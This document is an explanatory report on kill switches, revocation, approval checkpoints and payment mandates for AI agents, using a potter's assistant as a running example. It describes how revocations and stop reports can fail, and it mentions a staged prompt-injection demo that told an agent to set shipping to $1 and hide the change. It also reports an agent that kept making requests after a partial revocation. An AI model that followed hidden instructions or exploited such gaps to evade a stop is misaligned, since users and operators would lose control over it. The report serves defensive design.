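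Ines would still have to decide what needs approval, because SoundGate can't detect that the email depends on the refund. If she marks only the refund, SoundGate releases the email at once, just as the framework did. If she also marks emails about refunds, SoundGate holds both, and she can reject both.

With SoundGate in place, no action got through during the pause in any of the same 1,200 live runs, and Khan reports that it blocked the failures he had found in all six frameworks. He also checked whether it interfered with ordinary work. In 20 τ-bench conversations with immediate approval, it released all 20 legitimate changes and added about a millisecond to each. The sample is small and Khan was testing his own program, but the rules are simple enough that the result is believable.

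All of this depends on every effect passing through SoundGate. If a developer adds a new payment tool and forgets to connect it, the tool makes payments without approval, and SoundGate doesn't detect them. To prevent this, Khan has the operating system block the tools' network connections to everything except SoundGate. The forgotten payment tool then fails with an error the first time it runs, and somebody will probably notice. He built these restrictions, and similar ones for files, for Linux. An operator has to set them up and maintain them.

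If a repeated action arrives with a new label, SoundGate treats it as new and may release it again. Even the simple rules were hard to program correctly. Khan's own checks showed that an early version could release a held action twice.

SoundGate can't recall a payment it has already released. When it is out of service, every action that depends on it stops. That is sensible for payments, but some people would find it hard to accept for routine mail.

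### What a stop report proves

SoundGate protects the tools that one operator has connected to it. It can't stop a job that is already in someone else's queue, like the order for boxes in Section 1. The purchasing agent that Ines shares with the weaver placed that order at noon, although she had cancelled the run, revoked the token and checked that the program had exited. Zhu and Wang explain what a report of each of those three events proves.

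| Report at 7:04 | What it proves | Why the order can still go out at noon |
|---|---|---|
| "Run cancelled" | The other side accepted the request to cancel or tried to act on it | The job may already be in the purchasing agent's queue |
| "Token revoked" | The service that issued the token no longer accepts it | The purchasing agent may not need that token to finish a job it has already accepted |
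| "Program exited" | That program has ended on that computer | The queue and the reservation are on other companies' computers |

Checking the queues as well can still miss a job. The assistant's outgoing queue may be empty just before it sends a message, and the purchasing agent's incoming queue may be empty just before the message arrives. Both reports are accurate even though a job is still on its way.

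A revocation that reaches the right company may still not reach the computers that have to enforce it. *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt* (Liu, Yu and Zhang, 2026) tested this on 16 cloud machines. Eight *gateways* decided whether an agent's requests could reach a set of files and a database. Two receivers each passed revocations to four gateways. The researchers then cut the connection between one receiver and its gateways.

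That receiver still confirmed that it had received and stored the revocation. But the revocation never reached its gateways, and they let through 112 of the 225 test requests, each of which changed a file or a database record. Once the researchers restored the connection, the gateways refused all 225. The proportion reflects only how many requests the researchers had assigned to the disconnected gateways, and they say it isn't an estimate of how often revocations fail.

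Liu and colleagues divide a revocation into six stages. The issuer records it, queues a message about it, and gets an acknowledgement from the receiver. The receiver then stores it, every gateway enforces it, and no forbidden effect gets through. A settings page could accurately show "revoked" at the first stage. The researchers consider a revocation complete only if every gateway has confirmed it and a separate check of the files and database finds no forbidden change during a set period.

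The difference also appeared with a live agent that could react to refusals. When the revocation had reached the gateways, the agent made 31 further requests, and all of them failed. When the revocation had reached only the receiver, the agent made 344 further requests. All of them went through, and 145 changed something.

### Three verdicts on whether authority has ended

Zhu and Wang propose a procedure for establishing that a withdrawn permission can't lead to any further actions. In Ines's case, it would start at 7:04, when she withdraws her permission in a central record. From then on, nobody can use the permission to create new jobs or keys, and the record lists every message that services have already sent under it. At this point, the job in the purchasing agent's queue would still go through, because it was created before the withdrawal.

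Each service that could act on the permission then sets up a *fence*, a rule to refuse anything that depends on the withdrawn permission. Suppose the supplier's fence is in place at 7:05. If the supplier accepted an order at 7:04:30, the order stands, but the supplier must report it. When the purchasing agent tries to turn the reservation into an order at noon, the supplier refuses. The outcome of every message on the list must also be known, whether the other side accepted it, refused it or let it expire.

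The weaver's yarn order is unaffected because it never depended on Ines's permission. Zhu and Wang represent each shared job by the sets of permissions that would be enough for it. If the sets are {Ines} and {weaver}, either person's permission is enough, so the job can continue, but only after a new authorisation for exactly the same work under the weaver's current permission. If the only set is {Ines, weaver}, the job needs both permissions and has to stop.

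The procedure ends in one of three verdicts:

- *Quiescent* means that every service has its fence, every old job and message is accounted for, and nothing further can happen under the withdrawn permission.
- *Not-Quiescent* means that there is evidence of something still active, such as the job in the queue.
- *Indeterminate* means that the evidence is missing or contradictory, for example because a service doesn't answer or can't list its jobs.

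At 7:04, the verdict for Ines is Not-Quiescent, because the job is known to be queued. It becomes Quiescent once the fences are up and the purchasing agent has dropped the job. If no one can see the purchasing agent's queue, the verdict stays Indeterminate however long she waits. Zhu and Wang don't count an hour of silence as success, as most software probably would, because a silent service may still hold an order for noon.

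"Quiescent" has a narrower meaning than it may seem. The purchasing agent can still be working on the weaver's orders, and any purchases the supplier accepted before its fence still stand.

Zhu and Wang tested the procedure with 17 scripted cases on a local system. The main comparison used an action that was already scheduled when the stop began. The action went through in both cases that relied on cancellation alone, and again when they withdrew the permission without a fence. With a fence, the local system refused the action in both cases, and also after a restart and when an out-of-date program attempted it. All 17 cases ended as expected, which is good evidence that the rules work as intended, but the tests did not include a real mail host, shop or bank.

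The procedure therefore depends on features that many companies probably don't offer today, including fences, lists of pending jobs and receipts for late orders. If Ines used it with her current supplier, the result would most likely be "Indeterminate". That would still help her more than "cancelled", because she would have a reason to phone the supplier before noon.

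## Kill switches in enterprise agent platforms

In a company, the person who notices a faulty agent often didn't set it up and may not know who did. The security team therefore needs controls that work on any employee's agent. Okta, CrowdStrike, ServiceNow and Microsoft sell such controls. The first three use the words "kill switch", but the four companies' products cut off different things.

### The count at the end of 2025

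The AI Agent Index, by Staufer and colleagues, covers 30 agents, chosen from 95 candidates found with the help of language models. Each agent had to be able to act with little supervision and make changes through tools, and customers had to be able to use it without programming skills. It also had to attract wide public interest or come from a major developer. Thirteen of the 30 were enterprise platforms, on which businesses build agents for work such as customer support.

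The researchers filled in 45 fields for every agent from public documents, and a second person checked each entry. They gave the companies four weeks to correct mistakes, so those behind the four agents with no documented stop could dispute that finding. The researchers received substantive comments on only 4 of the 30 agents.

Requiring approval for an agent's actions doesn't necessarily make up for having no way to stop the agent. HubSpot Breeze, one of the four, requires approval by default, but an agent that starts automatically can work in the background without approval.

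Suppose the company that sells Ines her clay has 40 agents, and one starts quoting wrong prices. If the company uses one of the platforms that can only stop every agent at once, an employee must either let the wrong prices go out or also halt the other 39 agents, which confirm orders and book deliveries.

Nobody seems to have repeated the count for 2026, and the four agents without a documented way to stop them may have gained one since. Companies can now also buy a kill switch separately from the platform that runs their agents.

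### What each switch cuts off

Okta, which runs login systems for other companies, has a kill switch that stops an agent from getting new tokens. According to Okta, an administrator has to disable the agent's record, its linked application, and the authorization server that issues its tokens by hand. Any other programs that get tokens from the same server would presumably lose access too.

Okta's kill switch doesn't trigger automatically, even if an agent breaks a policy, though Okta plans to add automatic triggers. Until then, it tells customers who need a fast response to set up monitoring alerts and keep written instructions for stopping an agent by hand. The speed of that response depends on whether someone is available to read the alert.

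CrowdStrike, a security company, released its AI Kill Switch on November 3, 2026. It works through a *gateway*, a program that passes an agent's requests to an AI model and can refuse them. EconoTimes' *CrowdStrike Launches AI Kill Switch as Wider Agent Controls Remain in Development* (2026) reports that the switch blocks one agent's access to its models without shutting down the model provider. The block is narrower than the withdrawal of two Claude models in June, which affected every customer. But it would not affect an agent that reaches its model by another route or uses one on its own computer.

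CrowdStrike's kill switch probably controls only model access so far. On its own blog, CrowdStrike (2026) summarises the product as control over model access that will "lay the foundation" for containing agents. According to EconoTimes, the company is still developing its controls over devices, cloud services and identities, and has given no date for terminating agents on devices. The press release, however, reads as if the switch already did more. Slashdot's *Can CrowdStrike's New 'AI Kill Switch' Shut Down Rogue AI Agents?* (2026) quotes a passage in which a defender can terminate the agent "where it runs", keep it from launching again and cut off its network access.

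ServiceNow sells software that large companies use to manage internal work, such as IT requests. Its AI Control Tower keeps a register of a customer's agents, including those that run on other companies' clouds. Chief executive Bill McDermott says the product can pause, redirect or stop any of the customer's agents in a single action (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Your company’s AI could delete everything in 9 seconds*).

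ServiceNow's president, Amit Zavery, demonstrated this on stage in May. In a simulated alert, an agent received hidden instructions to set shipping to $1 and leave no record of the change. Zavery pressed one button, and the system revoked the agent's permissions, traced its actions and opened an urgent security incident. ServiceNow wrote the scenario, and customers did not get the feature until after the conference. The demonstration is also weak evidence that the button can stop "any agent", because an agent on someone else's cloud stops only if the services it uses enforce the revocation. Liu and colleagues showed in their test of gateways that a system can confirm a revocation that some gateways never receive.

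Microsoft divides the job of stopping agents between two products. One is Agent 365, a register of agents with controls for administrators, which became generally available in May (Microsoft, 2026). Its "Block" button removes an agent from everyone who has installed it and prevents others in the organisation from using it. But according to *Microsoft Agent 365* (Pentyala, 2026), blocking an agent built with SharePoint or Microsoft Foundry affects only its availability in Copilot Chat, Microsoft's workplace chatbot. If the clay company also ran a Foundry agent behind its website, blocking that agent would presumably not stop it from quoting prices there.

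The second product, Entra Agent ID, gives agents their own identities in a company's login system. Microsoft lets customers disable them at three levels:

- A single agent can no longer get tokens.
- Disabling a *blueprint*, the template behind a group of agents, blocks them all and prevents anyone from creating more.
- A set of policies can block every agent identity in the organisation.

The blueprint level is useful when several agents share a fault. If the clay company made twelve pricing agents from one blueprint, it could stop them together and leave the other 28 agents running.

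Microsoft's *Disable agent identities in your tenant* lists three policies for blocking every agent. One covers agents that use their own identity, and another covers agents with their own user account, which may include a mailbox. The third stops people from signing in to agents, which also stops agents from acting on their behalf. An administrator who sets only the first would miss agents that use an employee's access, because Microsoft doesn't apply agent policies to them. Without any such policy, Entra allows every token request from an agent, according to Microsoft.

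Older agents can fall outside these policies. Earlier versions of Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents, may have registered them as ordinary applications. EntraDiff's *Microsoft Entra Agent ID*, which tracks changes to Microsoft's documentation, records that Microsoft began automatically moving these agents to agent identities in September 2026.

Entra also supports agents built on other companies' platforms, including n8n, one of the four for which the Index found no documented stop. A company could cut an n8n agent off from everything that Entra protects, but the workflow would keep running in n8n.

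| Control | What it cuts off | What can continue |
|---|---|---|
| Okta's kill switch | New tokens | The program, its model and any tokens it already holds |
| CrowdStrike's AI Kill Switch | Requests to the model through a connected gateway | The program, its tokens and commands already running |
| ServiceNow's AI Control Tower | Any agent and its permissions, according to ServiceNow | Work on outside services that haven't enforced the revocation |
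| "Block" in Agent 365 | Employees' use of the agent in Microsoft 365 apps | A SharePoint or Foundry agent outside Copilot Chat |
| Disabling in Entra Agent ID | New tokens for one agent, a blueprint's agents or all agents | The program, its model and keys from other systems |

Switches for identities and models can each stop things the other can't. If the pricing agent has started a script that updates 5,000 prices one by one, blocking the model doesn't stop the script, because it needs no further instructions. Blocking new tokens stops it once its current token expires. An agent that has lost its Entra tokens may still hold a key from another system, and blocking the model prevents the agent from planning how to use that key.

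Neither switch restores the old prices. Slashdot also quotes Apeksha Kaushik, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, who calls a kill switch "an emergency brake, not a rewind button". She adds that how well it works depends on how quickly somebody detects the problem and whether an attacker has already compromised the security system.

### Fifty minutes after a revocation

Suppose the pricing agent gets a token at 9:00 that is valid for 60 minutes, and an administrator revokes it at 9:10. The login system records the revocation immediately. But the price database checks only that the token's signature is genuine and that it is not yet 10:00. Both checks still succeed, so the database accepts the token for another 50 minutes, during which an agent making a request every six seconds can make 500 more.

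Disabling an agent without revoking its tokens can leave it with access. Okta warns that disabling all three components only prevents new tokens from being issued, and that existing ones stay valid until they expire unless an administrator explicitly revokes them. Microsoft's organisation-wide policies apply when an agent requests a token, so they may not cancel tokens already issued.

Shorter token lifetimes reduce the delay. With five-minute tokens, the agent can continue for at most five minutes after the administrator acts, and for two and a half minutes on average if the stop comes at a random moment. These limits hold only if the agent can't renew its token. Many programs hold a second, longer-lasting credential for getting new tokens, and the administrator has to disable that as well.

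An agent with a five-minute token also has to renew it twelve times an hour instead of once. The extra traffic is trivial for 40 agents, but the agents depend more on the login system. If that system fails for ten minutes, every agent with a five-minute token loses access during the failure. With 60-minute tokens issued at different times, about five in six agents wouldn't need to renew in those ten minutes.

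A *live check* removes most of the delay. The database checks the token with the login system before accepting each request, so a revocation takes effect at the next request. This makes every request slightly slower, and the login system has to handle a check for each one. If the login system doesn't respond, the database must either refuse legitimate requests or risk accepting a revoked token. As a compromise, the database can cache each result for a short time.

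| Arrangement | Longest use after revocation | Contacts with the login system per hour, at 600 requests |
|---|---|---|
| 60-minute token, no live check | 60 minutes | 1 |
| 5-minute token, no live check | 5 minutes | 12 |
| 60-minute token, checked at every request | None after the check works | 601 |
| 60-minute token, with each answer remembered for 30 seconds | 30 seconds | 121 |

A company can use different arrangements for different actions. The price database could make a live check with the login system before it changes a price, but rely on a five-minute token when the agent only looks up a price. This would limit the damage from a stolen or revoked token without sending every routine lookup to the login system.

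The receiving service has to support live checks, and the company may have no say in that if another firm runs the service. An administrator can look this up before an incident and list the services that need a separate phone call or account suspension, because it is too late to read the documentation once wrong prices are going out.

### Agents whose owner has left

Microsoft's Entra Agent ID goes further than most registers in making a person answerable for each agent. An agent can have an *owner*, who manages its technical side, and a *sponsor*, who answers for its purpose and decides whether the company still needs it. Owners are optional, but every agent identity must have at least one sponsor at creation. An employee who creates an agent without naming a sponsor usually becomes its sponsor.

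When a sponsor leaves the company, Entra automatically passes the role to the sponsor's manager. This addresses the problem, described in Section 5, that the name of an agent's owner goes out of date. But the manager may inherit dozens of agents without knowing what any of them does. Microsoft offers an automatic email about the change, which at least tells the manager that the agents exist.

A group can also be a sponsor, and then every member can act. The agent still has a sponsor if one person leaves, but members of a large group may each assume that somebody else is watching it.

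Agent 365 deals with abandoned agents separately. Microsoft's *Admins can manage ownerless Copilot agents with new lifecycle controls* (2025) announced that administrators can find agents whose creators have left, then review, block or delete them, or assign a new owner. An administrator still has to look at the list and find someone who understands the agent.

Microsoft has since added a way to disable and delete unused agents automatically. In March, a customer wanted to notify owners when an agent had gone unused for 30 days, but Microsoft (2026) said Agent 365 didn't support this yet. EntraDiff now lists a preview policy in Entra that notifies owners after 60 days of inactivity, disables the agent after 90 days and deletes it after 455. An administrator has to enable the policy. The year between disabling and deletion is sensible because a company may not realize it needs an agent until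 an annual report is missing.

Checking for inactivity is a poor way to find abandoned agents that still run every day. If the clay company closes a warehouse and nobody stops the agent that orders packing boxes for it, the agent keeps ordering and so looks active. Another preview feature lets a company require an agent's sponsor to confirm periodically that the agent is still needed. That would catch the box orders, as long as the sponsor reads the request before confirming.

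Deliberately retiring an agent may not fully disable it. Rencore, which sells governance tools for Microsoft's platforms, checks for what it calls a "half-decommissioned" agent. Someone has disabled the agent's user account, which turns off its mailbox and Teams presence, so colleagues would reasonably conclude that it was gone, but its separate agent identity can still get tokens.

### Agents outside the register

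A central switch is useful only if the security team can find the agent, and Microsoft's lists of agents don't necessarily match. Topedia's *Agent Registry is moving from Microsoft Entra to Agent 365* (2026) explains that an employee needs the AI Administrator role to see all agents in Agent 365 and the Agent ID Administrator role to see all agents with an Entra identity. An incident responder with only one of these roles could miss an agent, so a company should probably give its response team both.

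Agents on employees' own computers are harder to find. An employee can install OpenClaw much as Yue did, without telling anyone. Microsoft offers early-access customers a page that shows which Windows devices are running it, and plans to add other agents, including Claude Code and GitHub's command-line agent. Administrators can then block "common ways that OpenClaw runs", though Microsoft doesn't promise to block every way.

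In September, SiliconANGLE's *CrowdStrike launches Falcon Guardian to police AI agents at the endpoint* (2026) reported that Falcon Guardian finds agents inside a company and shuts down those the security team hasn't approved. The product later gained the kill switch. In November, CrowdStrike was still working on terminating agents on devices, so the earlier feature may mainly keep unapproved programs from running. It's worth asking CrowdStrike what happens to an agent that is halfway through a task.

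CrowdStrike, which sells tools for finding AI applications, says its software has detected more than 1,800 different ones on customers' devices. That count covers all its customers, so a single business would have far fewer, and many of the applications may not be agents. Still, the number makes it doubtful that a company could keep a complete register by asking employees what they use.

Device monitoring also can't find an agent that an employee runs on a personal computer and connects to a work account. The company can still revoke the agent's access, but if the agent uses the employee's own login, the company may have to suspend the employee's account. That would stop the employee from working, even if the agent was only sorting mail.

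An administrator who blocks every registered agent could make the next faulty one harder to find. Microsoft warns that disabling all agent identities can push teams to use ordinary application identities, which are less transparent. Some of its own products may also fall back to identities without agent-specific tracking.

### Who may press the switch

Microsoft lets administrators, owners and sponsors disable an agent identity, but an employee listed only as the agent's manager can't. Microsoft's documentation was once inconsistent about whether a sponsor could turn the agent back on, but EntraDiff records a correction saying that only an owner or administrator can.

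It makes sense that sponsors can disable an agent but not restore it, because they often know that its behaviour is wrong without knowing why. That is enough to justify stopping the agent but not restarting it. However, a sponsor who disables the wrong agent on a Friday evening has to find someone else to restore it, and since owners are optional, that may have to be an administrator.

The other companies give a central switch to fewer people. Okta requires an administrator to use its switch. CrowdStrike, as quoted by Slashdot, says an "authorized administrator" triggers its own switch and the system records every action. ServiceNow also lets staff without an administrator's role cancel a running workflow from the record it is working on. This doesn't prevent the next run, but the person who sees the problem can stop the current one while an administrator turns off the trigger.

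The clerk at the clay company who notices the wrong prices is probably not an administrator, owner or sponsor, and so lacks the authority to stop the agent. That authority was also mostly missing in Perez's cases of economic harm. Giving it to employees like this one would address the problem, but some clerks will stop agents that are working correctly.

A rough calculation suggests when such mistakes are worth accepting. Suppose checking the pricing agent takes an hour. Stopping it for that hour costs $500 in delayed quotes, while letting it run costs $5,000 if its prices are wrong. Stopping is cheaper on average if the chance of a fault is above 10%, so the company would still save money on average if the clerk were wrong four times out of five.

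The answer changes if the clerk can only stop all 40 agents at once. At $500 each, stopping them for an hour costs $20,000, so it would be a bad choice even if the clerk were certain that the prices were wrong. A company that can stop agents one at a time can safely let more people do it, which is another reason the missing controls in the Index matter. The calculation would be different if all 40 agents had been compromised or if the faulty one could delete the customer database.

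Some of Microsoft's wider controls have surprising side effects. EntraDiff notes that disabling a blueprint in every organisation that uses it can make agents fail at other companies, so a software supplier trying to fix one agent could interrupt all its customers' agents. A company can stop Security Copilot, Microsoft's assistant for security teams, from creating agent identities by deleting all of the assistant's computing capacity. This also turns off the assistant, which the security team might need for an investigation at the time.

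An attacker who gained an administrator's account could use a company-wide switch to halt the business. A company could therefore let any responsible employee pause one agent but require two administrators to block all agents. Needing a second administrator adds a delay, so both have to be reachable at night, and the company should decide beforehand what happens if one doesn't answer.

Microsoft recommends trying its organisation-wide policies in "report-only" mode first, which records what they would block without blocking it. This is good advice but hard to follow during an emergency. A company can instead prepare the three policies in advance and review the report-only results after adding new agents, so that administrators know what enforcing the policies would interrupt.

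Automatic triggers act faster than a clerk or an administrator. In Entra, a company can set a policy that blocks any agent whose risk level is high, and marking an agent as compromised sets its risk level to high. Entra can also flag warning signs such as a sudden increase in sign-ins. But the clay company's agents would probably sign in more often during a sale, so a spike alone is a weak reason to stop them. It would be reasonable to temporarily block one agent and alert its sponsor after a spike, but not to block all 40.

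Someone must decide separately whether to restart a stopped agent. Microsoft advises customers to re-enable an agent after a false alarm, but to replace its credentials first if an attacker compromised it. Otherwise, turning the agent back on could also restore the attacker's access.

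## Stopping an agent that spends money

When a user stops an agent, the shop and the bank involved in a payment may not know. Card payments also developed around a person pressing "buy", and nobody presses it when Ines's assistant reorders clay at seven in the morning. Several companies have therefore designed ways for a user to approve purchases in advance.

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), an open set of technical rules, in September 2025. In April 2026, it donated AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that sets standards for signing in online. With the donation, it released version 0.2, which supports purchases made while the user is absent.

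### What a payment mandate contains

AP2 relies on *mandates*, digitally signed records of what the user has approved. According to AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, each purchase needs two. The checkout mandate covers the goods and goes to the shop, while the payment mandate covers the money and goes to the companies that handle the payment. Both start out "open", as lists of conditions, and the agent "closes" them when it finds a purchase that meets those conditions.

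Suppose that on June 1 Ines moves her assistant's clay orders to AP2. The assistant drafts the open mandates, and a screen that no AI model controls shows them to her. She approves these conditions with her fingerprint:

- four bags of stoneware per order
- from either of two named suppliers
- at most $150 per order and $300 in total
- paid with the studio's debit card
- until June 30

The mandates also name the assistant's own signing key, so a thief who copies them can't use them without that key.

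AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* divides the checks among three companies. The shop compares its cart with the checkout mandate. A "credential provider", such as a digital wallet, checks the payment mandate before it releases a token for this purchase. The shop's payment processor then checks that the token belongs to this cart. All three must use ordinary program code for these checks, not a language model, and must refuse if they don't recognise a condition. The shop can also send the agent back to get Ines's approval of the final cart.

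AP2's designers assume that nobody can reliably keep malicious text from misleading an agent, so they treat the agent as a potential attacker. A misled agent might choose the more expensive supplier, but the wallet should still block spending over $300.

A budget covers the whole life of a mandate and doesn't reset each month, so if Ines signed a $3,600 mandate to cover a year, the assistant could spend it all in June, in 24 orders of $150. Signing a new $300 mandate every month would prevent this.

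The documentation is also inconsistent about units. It defines the limit per payment in whole cents, but its example limit is 100.50, which looks like dollars. The example budget is 1000.00, with no mention of cents. If one program wrote a $300 budget as 30,000 cents and another read it as dollars, the assistant could spend $30,000. Such mistakes are normal in version 0.2, but developers should test for this one before they connect a real card.

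Duplicate orders are harder to rule out. AP2 forbids an agent from using an open mandate for a second purchase unless the first has failed, but relies on the agent's own software to enforce this. Wallets, card networks and processors may reject duplicates but don't have to. AP2 also optionally lets an agent reuse a payment mandate at set intervals or on demand, which fits awkwardly with the rule against second purchases.

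### Expiry without revocation

AP2 recommends that an open mandate last only as long as the agent needs to finish the task. The documentation's example mandate, for a pair of gold sneakers, lasts an hour. An hour would be too short for an agent buying clay that could run out on any day in June.

Version 0.2 defines no message for telling a shop or wallet that Ines has withdrawn a mandate early. It only recommends that the shopping agent let users manage their active mandates and notify them of what it does. If Ines deletes the June mandate in her assistant's settings, the assistant should stop using it. But if the assistant has kept a copy and can still sign, the supplier and the wallet have no reason to refuse the mandate before June 30. Deletion therefore depends on the assistant, which AP2 treats as a potential attacker. Ines would do better to disconnect the assistant at the wallet, which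 can refuse to release a payment token whatever the assistant presents.

In *Mandato*, Racioppi (2026) proposes a stricter design, in which a checkpoint similar to SoundGate compares every action with a signed mandate and a list of revocations. If its copy of the list is too old, the checkpoint blocks the action. An outage could then delay Ines's clay, but a revoked order could get through only until the copy became too old. The same rule would suit AP2's wallets. Racioppi is still building the system and has published a test plan but no results.

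A later standard may fill the gap. The FIDO Alliance's *Standards for Trusted Agentic Interactions* lists revocation among the aims of the alliance's work on agents that sign in for their users.

### Visa's limits and Mastercard's log

Visa lets users set spending limits for an agent, choose merchant categories and require real-time approval for certain transactions, according to VentureBeat's *Visa launches Intelligent Commerce platform letting AI agents swipe your card safely*. According to Visa's *Security and Trust*, the network checks each agent's purchase in real time and replaces the card number with a token that only the authorised agent can use.

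A separate token for each agent makes it possible to stop one agent without cancelling the card. Visa offers developers an interface for managing these tokens throughout their life, which for card tokens normally includes suspending and deleting them. But that interface is for the companies that run agents, so Ines would need her provider or her bank to give her a button for stopping the agent.

Mastercard also has tokens for agents, but its main contribution to the shared standards is Verifiable Intent, which it developed with Google. PPC Land's *FIDO Alliance forms working groups to lock down AI agent payments* describes it as a tamper-proof log of the actions users have authorised. The log helps Ines prove afterwards that she never approved a $400 order, but it stops the order only if somebody checks it before paying.

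The bank often can't make that check. Shops, banks and card networks don't routinely exchange details of what a customer authorised an agent to do, according to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026). EMVCo, which manages technical standards for card payments, has published a draft framework to give them access to this information. Until they have it, Ines's bank may see only a plausible charge from a clay shop. *Law at the Speed of AI* reports that some banks have begun to block other companies' agents from customer accounts because they can't tell what the customer authorised. This protects the bank but also blocks purchases the customer wants.

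### One order of clay

Suppose Ines's clay runs low on Tuesday, June 9, and the assistant places an order under her June mandate. The times are invented, but the sequence of events follows AP2 and the usual course of a card payment.

1. At 7:00, the supplier's shop prepares and signs a cart of four bags for $120.
2. At 7:01, the assistant signs the closed mandates.
3. At 7:02, the wallet checks the payment mandate and releases a payment token.
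4. At 7:03, the assistant sends the token and the checkout mandate to the supplier, which asks for payment through its processor.
5. At 7:04, the bank approves the charge and sets aside $120.
6. At 5 p.m., the supplier ships the clay and submits the charge for settlement.
7. On Thursday, the supplier receives the money.

| Who | Last moment to stop the purchase | How | What remains afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
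| Agent provider | Just before 7:03 | Keeps the agent from sending the token | Asking the supplier to cancel |
| Ines | Just before 7:04 | Locks her card, if the lock also covers the agent's token | Asking the supplier to cancel, or disputing the charge |
| Bank | 7:04 | Declines the charge | Handling a dispute |
| Supplier | Just before 5 p.m. | Cancels the order and releases the $120 | Giving a refund |

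Pausing the assistant helps Ines only until 7:03. She can still lock the card until 7:04, and the wallet or card network may also invalidate the token. Once the bank has approved the charge, card rules generally require it to pay a supplier that has followed those rules. The supplier can still cancel until the end of the day, so at 7:10 Ines should phone the supplier before she phones her bank.

Instant bank transfers, which are planned for AP2, would remove most of that time. The money would reach the supplier within seconds of the bank's decision, and any later correction would be a refund.

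Few people could react within four minutes at seven in the morning, so the conditions Ines signed on June 1 protect her more than any stop button would on June 9. To have a real chance to object, she needs Visa's real-time approval or a similar approval step for larger orders.

### Rights to stop a payment

Laws in the United States and the EU also let people have their bank stop some payments. Legislators wrote these rules with payments such as gym memberships and electricity bills in mind.

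In the United States, Regulation E covers electronic transfers from consumers' bank accounts, including debit-card payments but not credit-card charges. A consumer can stop a *preauthorised transfer* by telling the bank at least three business days before its scheduled date. A phone call is enough, though the bank may require written confirmation within 14 days. The bank must keep blocking the payment even if the company submits it again.

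Ines's studio account probably doesn't qualify, because Regulation E protects only accounts opened mainly for personal, family or household purposes. Even if she paid from her personal account, the rule would fit her clay orders badly, because it defines a preauthorised transfer as one "authorized in advance to recur at substantially regular intervals". Her assistant buys when the clay runs low, which might be twice in June and not again until September.

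The notice period doesn't suit an agent's purchases either. To stop the June 9 payment, Ines would have had to tell her bank by June 4, five days before the assistant decided to buy anything. When a regular payment varies in amount, Regulation E also generally entitles the consumer to ten days' notice of the new amount. An agent that buys within minutes of finding that stock is low couldn't give that notice.

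An AP2 mandate with a "monthly" frequency wouldn't necessarily solve this. The setting only enforces a minimum gap between purchases and doesn't commit the agent to buying every month. A court might still find the payments regular enough if the assistant had bought clay every month for a year.

A different part of Regulation E may help more. A consumer who gives someone else a card is normally responsible for what that person spends, even beyond their instructions, until the consumer tells the bank that the person's transfers are no longer authorised. This rule doesn't require three days' notice, and the payments don't have to be regular. However, it refers to a "person", meaning a human being or an organisation, and software is neither. Ines could name both the assistant and the company that runs it when she notifies the bank, and ask the bank to cancel the token.

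EU law is a better match for irregular purchases. Under the second Payment Services Directive, a payer can withdraw consent to a series of payments, and any later payment in the series then counts as unauthorised. The payments don't have to be regular. But the payer has to withdraw consent before the payment order becomes irrevocable, and that moment depends on the kind of payment:

- A bank transfer becomes irrevocable when the payer's bank receives the order.
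- A transfer set for a later date remains revocable until the end of the business day before that date.
- A direct debit has the same deadline, the end of the business day before the debit.
- A card payment, or another payment made through the seller, becomes irrevocable once the payer has given the seller consent.

If Ines's studio is in Lisbon, the last rule makes it important to know when she consented to the card payment. She signed the open mandate on June 1, and the assistant signed the closed one on June 9. If her consent dates from June 1, she could never have revoked it, because it became irrevocable before anyone had chosen the clay. It makes more sense to treat the June 1 signature as consent to a series of payments, which she can withdraw, and the June 9 signature as consent to one payment. The directive doesn't mention agents, so a court would have to decide. Banks can also contract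 out of these rules for business customers. The details may change because the EU is replacing the directive.

| What the agent buys | US three-day stop right | EU right to withdraw consent |
|---|---|---|
| Clay on the first of every month | Probably applies to a personal account | Applies to future orders |
| Clay whenever stock runs low | Probably doesn't apply | Probably applies to future orders |
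| One kiln, if its price falls below $2,000 | Doesn't apply | Applies until the payment becomes irrevocable |

EU law also entitles payers to a refund of some payments made through the seller if they request it within eight weeks. The payer must have authorised the payment without knowing the exact amount, and the amount must be higher than they could reasonably have expected. A $120 order under a $150 limit would be unlikely to qualify. If Ines signs a generous limit, she may find it harder to argue later that a charge surprised her.

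### When the contract outlasts the permission

Stopping a payment doesn't cancel the purchase. If Ines blocks the $120 payment but the supplier has a valid contract with her, she still owes the money.

She may owe it even if she had already revoked the assistant's authority. In agency law, revocation ends an agent's *actual authority*, the permission the principal (here, Ines) gave. But the agent can keep *apparent authority*, also called ostensible authority, if the principal's conduct leads someone else to reasonably believe that the permission still exists. *Law at the Speed of AI* cites the 1879 English case *Drew v Nunn*, in which a man had let a trader treat his wife as authorised to buy on his credit. The man then became insane, which ended her actual authority, but the trader didn't know and kept supplying her. After the man recovered, the court made him pay.

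The clay supplier could be in the trader's position. Suppose it has filled the assistant's orders for a year and Ines has paid for every one. On June 8 she revokes the assistant's authority but doesn't tell the supplier. If the assistant still manages to order on June 9, the supplier has good reason to think she wants the clay.

The law is unsettled on whether these rules apply directly to software. American legal scholars have traditionally treated a computer program as its user's tool, not as a legal agent. That may not help Ines much, because a court could treat an order from her tool as her own. Racioppi, whose signed mandates imitate the Italian law of delegated authority, also acknowledges that this reading isn't settled doctrine.

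An AP2 mandate could help either Ines or the supplier. It shows the supplier what she allowed, so the supplier could hardly rely on an order for $500 or one placed in July. But for a $120 order on June 9, the supplier has a signed, unexpired record of her permission. *AP2 Mandates*, part of a related shopping standard called UCP, describes the checkout mandate as proof that "protects business". Without a way to revoke the mandate early, that proof may also cover orders she no longer wanted.

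The simplest remedy is to tell the supplier. Apparent authority ends when the supplier can no longer reasonably believe that the assistant is allowed to order, so it should normally be enough for Ines to email, "My assistant may no longer order for me." Naming two suppliers in the mandate also helps here, because she has only two emails to write. If she had let the assistant buy from any shop, she wouldn't know whom to warn.

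Consumers in the EU can also usually withdraw from an online purchase within 14 days without giving a reason, even if an agent placed the order. Ines can't use this right for studio supplies because she buys them for her business.

### A legal kill switch

*Law at the Speed of AI* proposes a single system for ending an agent's legal authority and informing the other side. The system, called the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA), would register each agent and link it to a responsible person or company. A contract written partly in code would set out what the agent may do. A checkpoint, called a "legal interlock", would test each action against that contract before the agent could carry it out.

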